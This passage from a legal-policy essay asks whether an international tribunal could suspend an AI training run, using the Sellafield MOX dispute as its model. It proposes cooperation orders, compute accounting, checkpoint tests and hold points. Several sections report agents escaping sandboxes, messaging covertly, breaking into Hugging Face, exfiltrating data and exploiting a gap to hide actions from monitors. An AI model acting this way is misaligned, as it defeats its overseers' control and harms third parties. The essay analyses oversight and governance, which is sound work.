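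Other gains are easier to trace. The order led directly to the Dublin meeting and very probably to the answers to the 55 questions, many of which Britain had previously left unanswered. The shipping promises and the statement about consulting Ireland on THORP came from the hearings. Britain made them to persuade the judges that stronger measures were unnecessary, so Ireland gained something even from its unsuccessful requests. The visits and the sharing of monitoring data were political agreements that either government could have proposed without a court.

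The litigation also hindered cooperation. It stopped British officials from discussing the Sellafield paper in the British-Irish Council and tied the shipping figures to an argument about pleadings. Both governments had an interest in describing their contacts in ways that suited their case, so the joint reports, which both signed, are better evidence of improvement than either side's pleadings. But the joint reports were still the governments' own assessments, and nobody independent checked them.

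Ireland had predicted something like this result. It said in its Memorial that setting up a framework for cooperation was not a major problem, and that the real obstacle was disagreement about what information Ireland was entitled to see. The 2004 arrangements supplied much of the framework. No court settled that disagreement, and the one panel that ruled on a specific request for documents ruled against Ireland.

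### Why the plant closed

By early 2008 the plant, designed for 120 tonnes of fuel a year, had made about five tonnes in total. Its complicated automatic machinery repeatedly failed to work as designed. In 2010 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body that took ownership of Sellafield in 2005, agreed a plan with Japanese power companies to refit the plant.

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 then caused the accident at the Fukushima nuclear power station, and Japan's power companies could no longer be relied on as customers. On 3 August 2011 the Authority announced that the MOX plant would close because the commercial risk to British taxpayers had become too great. The plant had cost well over £1 billion to build and run, and made fewer than 20 tonnes of fuel in total.

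The decision to close the plant followed from the loss of customers and the state of the machinery, not from Ireland's case. No tribunal had ordered the plant to stop or limited its output, and its technical failures were unrelated to the consultations.

The MOX plant produced too little before it closed to generate the dozens of voyages that Ireland had feared in 2001. THORP kept reprocessing until 2018, well after 2007 to 2010, when Ireland had said the plant's existing contracts would end. But breakdowns, including a serious leak in 2005, explain much of that delay, and the rush of new contracts that Ireland expected from MOX customers never came.

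Ireland had a stronger case on the economics. During the British consultations in 1998, the energy economist Gordon MacKerron, who later became Ireland's expert witness, and two colleagues had objected that nothing guaranteed the plant a profit and that they knew of only one firm contract. The figures that Britain cut from the consultants' reports concerned the plant's economics, so the weakest part of the British case was a business plan that outsiders could not test.

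## Whether an AI training run would pass the test for suspension

Suppose that a company in state B plans a large training run and that state A objects. The company intends to start in 17 days, as BNFL did in December 2001, and to train for 90 days. It will use about as many chips as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) puts that number at more than 100,000. State A begins an arbitration and asks for an order suspending the run until the arbitrators have decided the case. If the arbitrators are in place 65 days from now, the run will be just over half complete by then and will finish six weeks later.

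A would first need a court that could hear its case. It would then have to show urgency, which Ireland failed to do. Whether A could show it depends mostly on what the model can reach during training.

### Which court could hear the objection

The International Court of Justice sits permanently, but it can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. They can consent for one case, through a clause in a treaty, or in advance by a declaration accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Fewer than half of the members of the United Nations have made such a declaration. The United States withdrew its own in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it over American support for armed rebels. China's government renounced its predecessor's declaration in 1972 and has not made a new one. Companies in the United States and China carry out most of the largest training runs. If B were either country,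 A could sue it at the International Court of Justice only if B agreed or an existing treaty clause covered the dispute.

A might have a better chance against the United Kingdom or Germany. Both have made declarations, and A could rely on a customary duty that the ICJ set out in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. The ICJ would also judge urgency over a longer period than the Hamburg tribunal did in Ireland's case. But declarations contain exceptions. The British one excludes any claim of which the United Kingdom has not had six months' written notice, and by then a 90-day run would be over.

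UNCLOS does not help, partly because the United States has never joined it. China has, but it refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea in 2013, and it rejected the award. The treaty also deals with the sea, and defines pollution as the introduction of substances or energy into the marine environment. A might therefore complain about warm water from a coastal data centre, but could hardly complain about a model trained there.

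The only binding international treaty on AI as such is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, point out that its principles are very general and do not specifically address the danger of human extinction. Two other defects are more serious for A. The convention largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, which includes training runs, and it leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose.

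The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have so far agreed to talk. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they announced a dialogue in September 2026 that would meet by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither text mentions a body that could settle a dispute. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen that November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, but they left this out of their written statements.

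A treaty that gave A a hearing would need at least four things:

1. Each member accepts a court's jurisdiction before any dispute arises, and cannot leave at short notice when it expects to lose.
2. Members owe each other a duty that A can accuse B of breaching, such as a duty to assess large training runs and prevent serious harm across borders.
3. A body that already exists can order binding measures within weeks, and can extend or cancel them until someone decides the case.
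4. Members announce large runs before they start, so that A does not have to learn the date from a company's lawyers, as Ireland did.

B would also need a law allowing it to stop a private company, whereas Britain owned BNFL and had to authorise its plant. No government with a leading AI industry has shown much sign of accepting these conditions, so the analysis below assumes a treaty that does not exist.

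### A run cut off from outside systems

Training a language model usually begins with pre-training, in which software repeatedly gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. No program carries out anything the model writes during this phase, so the model cannot affect a computer outside the cluster. Harm can come only later, when the company, a customer or a thief uses the model.

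A would lose its request against such a run for the same reason that Ireland lost, because the harm it feared from the finished model would not happen before the arbitrators took over. The one harm that could occur in that time is the theft of a half-trained model, and A would need evidence that somebody was likely to steal it in those weeks.

B would have a better answer on irreversibility than Britain had. The company can stop the run, save a checkpoint and resume from it months later. If A wins, the company can delete the weights, and it would have no contaminated machinery to take apart, as a MOX plant would. The staff would still know what they had learned about training such a model, and any unreported copy would remain. The arbitrators might also hesitate to order the destruction of a finished model with customers waiting for it, just as they might have hesitated to close a working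 MOX plant. But A would be exposed to harm only when the model is released, and it could ask for a measure against the release when the date came near.

B's case would be weakest on proof that the run really was cut off. This is fairly easy to believe in pre-training, because the software does not act on what the model writes, but much harder once the model can run programs inside a supposedly sealed computer. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web and, as far as the company knew, no live internet access. According to OpenAI's report, which Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes at length, the search tool returned nothing useful, and the model found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to a public chatbot on the internet. After the chatbot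 answered a test question about the capital of France, the model sent 18 more, four of them asking for further ways to reach the web.

The consequences were trivial, and an alert reached a human reviewer. But OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". If a court had asked B on 19 September whether the run was isolated, B would have wrongly said yes. At least where the model can execute code, a statement that a run is isolated would deserve the same suspicion as Britain's unchecked statement that BNFL could reverse the start-up.

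### Agents that use tools and networks

After pre-training, companies usually train the model further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a scoring program rewards success, and the software adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more frequent. To learn programming or research, a model has to run code, open files and sometimes use the web. Developers call such a model an agent. They normally confine it to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what its actions can affect.

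The sandboxes failed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own account, gives A most of the evidence it would need. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal software store that OpenAI had not meant for messages. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt the store in early July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents try to break into test software. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board and were online again. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and over the next day they spread through several of its server clusters. Redwood Research, which investigated the attack with the evaluation organisation METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and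 about 700 in the attack. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

A could point to a break-in on a third party's computers within days of a set of evaluations restarting, and then to the September run. Ireland could never name a comparable event. A could add that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the treaty gave A a right against intrusion into computers on its territory, such an intrusion would count as prejudicial action under the ITLOS test.

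B would have three replies. The first is that the July attack came from an evaluation with reduced safeguards, so it is weak evidence about training. This is only partly true. An agent first messaged another during a training run, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more frequent during a run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI thinks the behaviour probably began as a by-product of training agents to work in teams. The September incident also happened in training.

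The second reply, that the company has since repaired its controls, is stronger. OpenAI calculated that its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding system instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and 19 days after it published the result, a different model got around its network controls. The September run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

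B's third reply is that the damage was small and that money could repair it. Here the test of irreparable prejudice favours B. OpenAI says that the agents obtained limited private data at Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's own customers' data. Other agents examined American government websites that summer, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that they did not appear to have disclosed any non-public information. However, a company can pay for a security clean-up but cannot fully undo a publication, and in July some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. A similar incident involving medical records or the controls of a power station could cause irreparable prejudice. A would have to persuade the judges that the next intrusion could be that serious, and so far it has no example.

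A state that objects to a run by one of today's leading AI companies could, however, quote the company's own warnings, which are hard to dismiss as a neighbour's propaganda. BNFL never told anybody that its plant might be dangerous, but OpenAI has called the July attack a "warning shot" and classes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

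A would lack current information about this particular run. OpenAI staff had seen signs of the message board in late May, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know how significant they were. OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and Nolan (2026) reported that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. When OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the July attack, it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). It did give them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, far more than Ireland received about the MOX plant before it opened. In October the two organisations published a separate pilot review, which found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards,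 but they had not checked the fixes.

If B could produce a recent, independent test of the sandboxes, a court should probably refuse suspension. Without one, A's case would be good enough for some kind of halt, though the judges would still have to decide how long it should last. On this evidence, they could justify stopping the tool-using part of the run until someone outside the company had tested the controls, but not stopping all training until a final award.

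### A model that someone may already have copied

In the third variant, the run is over, and A believes that copies of the weights may have left the company or that the company is about to publish them. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model or train it further. Druzin and colleagues contrast AI, which is code that needs only enough computing power to run, with nuclear weapons, which take specialist knowledge and materials whose production governments can monitor. The largest models still need a lot of expensive hardware, so not everyone could use a stolen copy, but another government or a large company could.

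A would easily show irreversibility. OpenAI once postponed the release of a model that anyone could have downloaded, to allow more time for safety tests. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* notes that nobody can retract such a model's weights after release. No award could bring them back, whereas a court could at least have ordered Britain to close and dismantle its plant.

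Urgency depends on when the weights are copied. If the company will publish them next week, the case for a measure is stronger than Ireland's was, since the harmful step is certain, imminent and final. A measure against publication would also burden the company much less than a halt to training, because it could go on using and selling the model through its own servers. If the copies have already left, an order against B achieves very little, because B has no authority over a computer in a third country and suspending further training would not affect the copies. After July, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, but a measure like that works only while the owner holds every copy.

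A will usually not know which of these situations it is in. Nobody can see a file leave a data centre, and even the company may not know that its weights have been stolen. If a court waited for proof of copying, its order would come too late to help. The judges could instead ask whether the company controls its weights well enough, which it can show with access records and tests. This question is fairer to the host state than the one Ireland wanted to ask about the MOX plant, because a well-run company could answer it and win.

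### The cost of a short halt

Britain told ITLOS that a delay of a few weeks might drive BNFL's customers away. An AI company would probably say something similar about its rivals, but OpenAI has paused training voluntarily. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August. If the hold began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it lasted 39 days, the same as the time between Ireland starting arbitration and the ITLOS order. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the run.

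The second halt followed the September incident and covered training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and the company fixed the faults before resuming on 1 October. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

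A could argue from this that a company can halt a large run and resume it later without losing the model, so it would be hard for B to claim that a delay of a few weeks would do irreparable damage. A could add that the halt was useful, because the attacks on the idle systems exposed faults that agents in training might otherwise have found first.

The comparison with OpenAI's pause has limits. OpenAI wrote that strengthening its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no total. The $4 million to $15 million in Fortune's report of 18 August 2026 is an outside estimate of the computing costs of investigating the July attack, not of the pause. Smaller training runs and product work continued throughout. OpenAI also chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to restart, which a company under a court order could not do.

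A suspension order would also bind only B, so companies in every other country could use the time to catch up. When OpenAI announced its first pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. OpenAI accepted the risk of losing ground for up to 39 days because it thought its own systems were unsafe. That doesn't mean a company would accept the same risk as readily because a foreign government thought its systems were unsafe, or that it would get through a halt of a year or more without serious harm.

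### Eighteen months

The length of a halt matters more for AI than it did for the MOX plant because AI technology changes while a case is pending. About 18 months passed between the ITLOS order and the arbitrators' order of June 2003, which still did not decide the merits.

METR estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, measuring length by how long skilled people need for the task. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute both put the doubling time of such measures at about four months in 2026. If that pace held, task length would double 4.5 times in the 18 months between the two orders, an increase of about 23 times. If a model could do a 16-hour task at the time of the first order, its successors could do one of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, by the second. At the same rate, task length would grow by only about a quarter in the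 39 days that Ireland waited for the ITLOS order.

The figure of 23 is a rough illustration, because small changes in the assumed doubling time change it a lot. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, the factor is about six. With three months, close to METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024, it is 64. The measure is also nearing its upper limit. In May 2026 METR put one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least 16 hours", and said that its current tasks could not measure reliably beyond that. It attached a similar warning to its June figures. The measure requires success only half the time, which is a low standard for work that matters. Most of the tasks are in software, so they are weak evidence of ability in laboratory work or persuasion, and a longer task is not necessarily more dangerous.

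Even the lowest of the three factors would make a procedure like the one in the MOX case too slow. If the first court refused suspension, the run would have been over for more than a year by the time the arbitrators ruled, and A would probably be arguing about a model the company had already replaced. If the court granted suspension until the award, the company would lose most of the run's commercial value, whatever the arbitrators decided. A suspension order could at least have preserved both sides' positions in the MOX case while they argued, but a long suspension of a training run would in effect decide the dispute.

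This is a good reason for a court to keep any halt short and give it an end date. It is also a reason to avoid a handover like the one from ITLOS to the arbitrators. A body that ordered a 30-day halt would have to be able to hear the parties again on day 31.

### Precaution as an argument about AI

Ireland asked for precaution over a risk that the best evidence put close to zero. With AI the range of expert opinion is far wider. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Their argument runs as follows:

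1. Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival, but they cannot rule it out.
2. The harm would be irreversible, and humanity might get only one chance to avoid it, since people could not correct a powerful system that had escaped their control.
3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so a lack of certainty does not excuse states from acting against such a threat.
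4. Human rights law requires states to protect life, and this duty, read together with precaution, obliges them to regulate the development of AI.

The third step is the most disputed, and the MOX order left it open. Opponents of AI regulation also dispute the first step. During the debate over a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the industry group Chamber of Progress called such dangers "speculative fiction". In 2026, AI agents escaped their controls and attacked a real company, which weakens that objection but does not show that AI could destroy humanity.

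If A accepted the whole argument, it would have a good claim that B must have laws on AI, but not that B must stop this run. B could decide how to regulate, and might meet its duty with testing rules under which the run could go ahead. A would also have to show that B's duty to protect life extends to people in A, which is contested in human rights law.

Wolfrum's objection, that precaution would make provisional measures automatic for any applicant with a plausible fear, is stronger here than it was against Ireland. If a small chance of extinction were enough, every large training run would qualify for suspension, including A's own. The countries most likely to object would often be B's competitors, and B would suspect their motives. According to Condon, Trump told reporters in September 2026 that others wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead of China. A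 rule that let any treaty member stop any other member's run would confirm that suspicion, and few governments would sign the treaty.

Supporters of precaution can reply that wrongly delaying a run costs a company some money, while wrongly permitting one could, on the worst assumptions, kill everyone. But this comparison is the same for every run, so a judge cannot use it to decide which one to stop. It supports general rules that all members accept together, such as a common threshold for testing before training. A court hearing one complaint about one company is badly placed to make such rules.

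The milder version of precaution, under which the applicant must first produce credible evidence, is still useful in an individual case, because once A had produced that evidence the judges could refuse to count the remaining uncertainty in B's favour. A would fail this test against a sealed pre-training run, but would have a fair chance against tool-using agents whose sandboxes no independent party had tested. Its best chance would be against the imminent publication of weights, if it could show what a stranger might do with the model. In the last two cases the company holds most of the evidence, and A would need it before the run or the release, because a pleading a year later would be too late.

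## What a cooperation order for a training run would contain

In 2001 ITLOS left the two governments to work out what cooperation required. They disagreed about it at their first meeting, and Britain sent most of its answers after the plant had started. A 90-day training run leaves less time for such arguments, so judges who wanted state B to cooperate with state A would have to put the details into the order. The three aims of the 2001 order still make a good outline. "Possible consequences for the Irish Sea" would become possible consequences for people and computers in A, so A would have no claim to facts that concern only the company's business.

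### What the host state would hand over

Ireland asked 55 questions, and Britain replied that many of them fell outside the dispute. The judges could prevent that by listing what B has to supply:

1. when the run starts, how long it should last, and when the company will first let the model use tools or execute code;
2. the number and type of chips and the total amount of computation, as a range;
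3. which outside systems the model could reach, who last tried to break out of the sandboxes and with what result, and how long staff need to stop the run;
4. test scores for the company's previous model and for agreed checkpoints of the new one;
5. every occasion in the past year when one of the company's models reached a system without permission, and when staff noticed.

B loses almost nothing by disclosing the dates, yet Ireland had to get such dates from BNFL's lawyers. Containment and past incidents matter most to A, but a company has the most reason to be brief about them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The number is a plaintiff's allegation, but it gives A a good reason to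 demand a full list instead of relying on what the company has published.

B's assurances alone would not be enough, because most of the items on this list would depend on logs inside a private company. Britain's promises about ships similarly turned out to depend on contracts that Ireland could not see.

### Three ways to monitor a run

The simplest method is compute accounting, which measures how much computation a run uses. An inspector multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. Suppose the company declares 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second (about that of Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022), and reaches 40 per cent of that speed. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the run would use about 3 × 10^26 operations.

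The inspector then compares the result with the company's logs, which record each chip's task, and with the electricity meter. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the run should draw about 140 megawatts. The meter is useful because it does not depend on the company's software.

This method would expose a run much larger or longer than B had declared. It would also help show whether a company had stopped training, but the inspector would still need the logs because chips serving customers also use electricity. The method does not measure what the model has learned, and two runs of the same size can produce models of very different ability if one company has better training methods. It also misses chips that the company rents elsewhere.

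Checkpoint evaluations look at ability directly:

1. The company saves a copy of the model at an agreed point, such as halfway through pre-training.
2. Evaluators load the copy on separate computers. A half-trained model only continues text, so they first give it some quick extra training to make it follow instructions.
3. They connect it to the tools an agent would use and set it a fixed series of tasks, such as breaking into test software or getting out of a sandbox.
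4. They compare the scores with earlier checkpoints and with limits that the two states have agreed.

Companies already allow some of this. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 the outside tests covered subjects including hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. If scores rose from one checkpoint to the next, A would have a warning before the run ended. But a low score may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right way to bring out an ability. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 Anthropic paper, which argues that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

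*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gives further reasons why testing only the final checkpoint is not enough. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the controls around the model as on the model itself. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Testing earlier checkpoints helps only with the first problem.

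The third method puts evaluators inside the laboratory. They would need security clearance, company computers, and permission to read the code, the records of what agents did in training, and the monitoring alerts. To test a claim such as "our monitors catch attempts to reach the internet", they would search the records for such attempts and count how many had raised an alert. They could also plant test agents that misbehave on purpose. They would interview staff to learn where else to look.

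Only evaluators of this kind can compare what the company has told its government with what happened. They might have understood the importance of the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May, which managers failed to recognise. But evaluators cannot find what nobody recorded, and there may be too much material to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside investigators of the July attack had six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

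### Thresholds and hold points

The third aim of the 2001 order was to devise measures against pollution "as appropriate". Neither government had to delay anything while they talked. A stronger order would use hold points, stages in a project at which the operator must stop until someone else completes a check. The MOX plant already had one, because BNFL needed the nuclear regulator's approval before it introduced plutonium. ITLOS could have told Britain to withhold that approval until the consultations were over. The regulator approved this step while Ireland was still waiting for answers to most of its questions.

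A training run has two natural places to stop. The first is between pre-training and training with tools, because the model cannot act on other computers before then. The second is before the company gives up control of the weights by publishing or transferring them. The order would also require a stop if the run crossed an agreed threshold at any other time.

A threshold has to be something evaluators can observe, such as an agent contacting a computer outside its sandbox, which can be checked in a log. A threshold like "the model is dangerous" would only restart the dispute. Governments should agree on the thresholds before the run, because afterwards each will know which reading of the results suits it.

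Test results need more careful interpretation than events in a log. If evaluators let an agent try to escape 100 times and it never succeeds, a standard rule of thumb lets them be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100. But about 1,200 agents were on the message board in July, and at a rate of 3 per cent, 36 of them would escape. To be equally confident of less than one expected escape among 1,200 agents, the evaluators would need about 3,600 attempts with no escapes. Even this assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real training, but the agents in July helped each other. The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's report that Astra never attacked the surrounding system in its test.

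Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes broader conditions. It argues that a developer can safely continue only if it can confidently claim that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These claims would be useful before a release, but at the first hold point nobody could yet have evidence from internal use of the new model. They also concern loyalty to the developer, and A would suffer just as much if an obedient agent broke into A's computers because somebody had given it a badly designed task.

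During a hold, the company would save a checkpoint and use the chips for something else. The evaluators would run their tests, and B would answer A's questions. The hold would end on a fixed date unless the judges extended it because of something the evaluators had found. A would not have a veto and could not extend the hold by prolonging the talks.

### A timetable for a 90-day run

Suppose the court makes its order on 1 February 2027, 17 days before the run starts, and the company plans 60 days of pre-training and 30 days of training with tools. As in 2001, the states have 14 days to submit their first reports.

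| Day | Date | The run | The two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 February | Preparation | Each names an official who can answer for its government |
| 3 | 4 February | Preparation | B supplies the dates, size, containment details and incident list |
| 7 | 8 February | Preparation | First meeting; evaluators start work on site |
| 14 | 15 February | Preparation | Both report to the court on thresholds, containment and remaining disagreements |
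| 17 | 18 February | Pre-training starts | B confirms the declared size |
| 47 | 20 March | Pre-training half complete | Evaluators report on a checkpoint and on computation so far |
| 65 | 7 April | Pre-training continues | The arbitrators take over and can change the order |
| 70 | 12 April | Pre-training continues | Evaluators attack the sandboxes that the agents will use |
| 77 | 19 April | First hold point | Consultation on the test results, for 14 days at most |
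| 91 | 3 May | Training with tools starts at the latest, unless the arbitrators extend the hold | Evaluators read the alerts every day |
| 121 | 2 June | Run ends; second hold point before any transfer of the weights | Final report to the arbitrators |

Without the hold, the run would end on 19 May. A full 14-day stop would lengthen it by about 16 per cent, and a company whose sandboxes passed on 12 April might not have to stop.

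The timetable works because pre-training gives everyone two months in which little can go wrong outside the laboratory. Some runs skip pre-training because the company is training an existing model further, with tools. In that case agents could be active on 18 February, three days after the first reports. Ireland had equally little time in December 2001.

A 30-day run would end on day 47, before the arbitrators were in place. A six-week assessment that began on day 7 would finish on day 49. Fortnightly reporting would produce only two more reports during the run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were back online only three days before the break-in, and governments do not exchange information that quickly. For short runs, the useful checks therefore have to happen beforehand and cover the company's sandboxes and monitors in general, and an automatic stop has to deal with problems during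 the run. The judges would also have to treat several short runs on the same model as one, or a company could divide its training to stay below every threshold.

### What existed by December 2026

Several parts of such an order already existed, mostly as agreements between companies and evaluators. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic went further in carrying this out, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive such access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic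 cannot veto their findings. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the contents.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic planned three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, was in that tier when it reviewed a chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

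OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and chose four organisations to take part. METR would examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which is close to what A would want. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would help OpenAI's researchers monitor training. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, would review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

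Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an assessment that was to start in early December and last six weeks. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For A, the restriction on internal models would be a serious defect, since a model in training is an internal model.

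Critics considered the programme a retreat. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that nobody had access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, according to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A would need that check because B's assurances to the court would rest on those commitments.

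Both programmes offer more than Ireland had at Sellafield in 2001. But the companies chose the evaluators, who have no duty to any foreign government, and the pilots are too slow for a court, since four months is longer than the whole run in the timetable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. Continuous presence would help A a great deal, since evaluators who already knew the systems could answer a court's question in days. But a quarterly report could still arrive after a 90-day run had finished.

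OpenAI has also proposed that a developer should have a safety case before frontier training continues. This resembles a hold point, except that the company writes the safety case itself. The safety case for the September run wrongly assumed that the model had no internet access, so under a cooperation order someone outside the company would have to test each assumption before the hold ended. Transluce has permission to read OpenAI's safety case documents, which is a small step towards that.

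The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed in September, is voluntary. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. By November, OpenAI was presenting its four assessments as part of how it meets the pledge. An American government that had to answer A could point to audits, but the accord would not give it the legal power to make a company produce one.

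The European Union has the strongest legal tool. Under its AI Act, a company that intends to sell a model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training will use more than 10^25 operations. The run in the example would pass that figure on its third day. The Commission can demand documents and information about such a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. It can also restrict the model's sale in Europe, but it cannot order a laboratory in another country to stop training. An objecting government inside the Union would probably get more by pressing the Commission to use these powers than by bringing its own case.

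In September the United States and China, which host most of the largest runs, announced an incident channel. Such a channel carries news once something has gone wrong, but A needs to know about a run before it starts. President Trump rejected "globalist regulation" at the November summit in Shenzhen, which gave little reason to expect that the channel would become a forum for objections to particular runs. Even so, a telephone line that both governments answer would be useful in the hours after an escape.

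### Secrets, rivals and private companies

A company will object first that the information is valuable. Anthropic considers computing and training details commercially sensitive, and thinks that malicious actors could use some of its safety information. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it withholds model architecture from METR for fear of leaks, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Ireland lost its OSPAR case over figures that Britain had withheld as commercial, so judges are likely to take such arguments seriously.

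A cooperation order should separate the people who see the evidence from the government that receives the conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the text in which the models reason before answering, and non-public information about how they monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved what it could disclose. An outside reviewer can also check the redactions, as METR (2026) did when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed the cuts by four criteria, including their scope and whether the stated reasons were good.

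Under a court order, the judges would have to approve the cuts instead of the company, and A should have a say in choosing the evaluators so that it isn't relying on people the other side picked. But evaluators who hold several companies' secrets become a target themselves. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its public systems. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

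Military value is harder to deal with. UNCLOS lets states exclude disputes over military activities from compulsory settlement, and an AI treaty would almost certainly do the same. The same model may write software for a bank and plan operations for an army, so a government could call nearly any large run military. The judges could limit the exemption to runs that the armed forces pay for and control, but governments with a leading AI industry would probably refuse that limit. Without it, the order would cover only the runs that B was willing to discuss.

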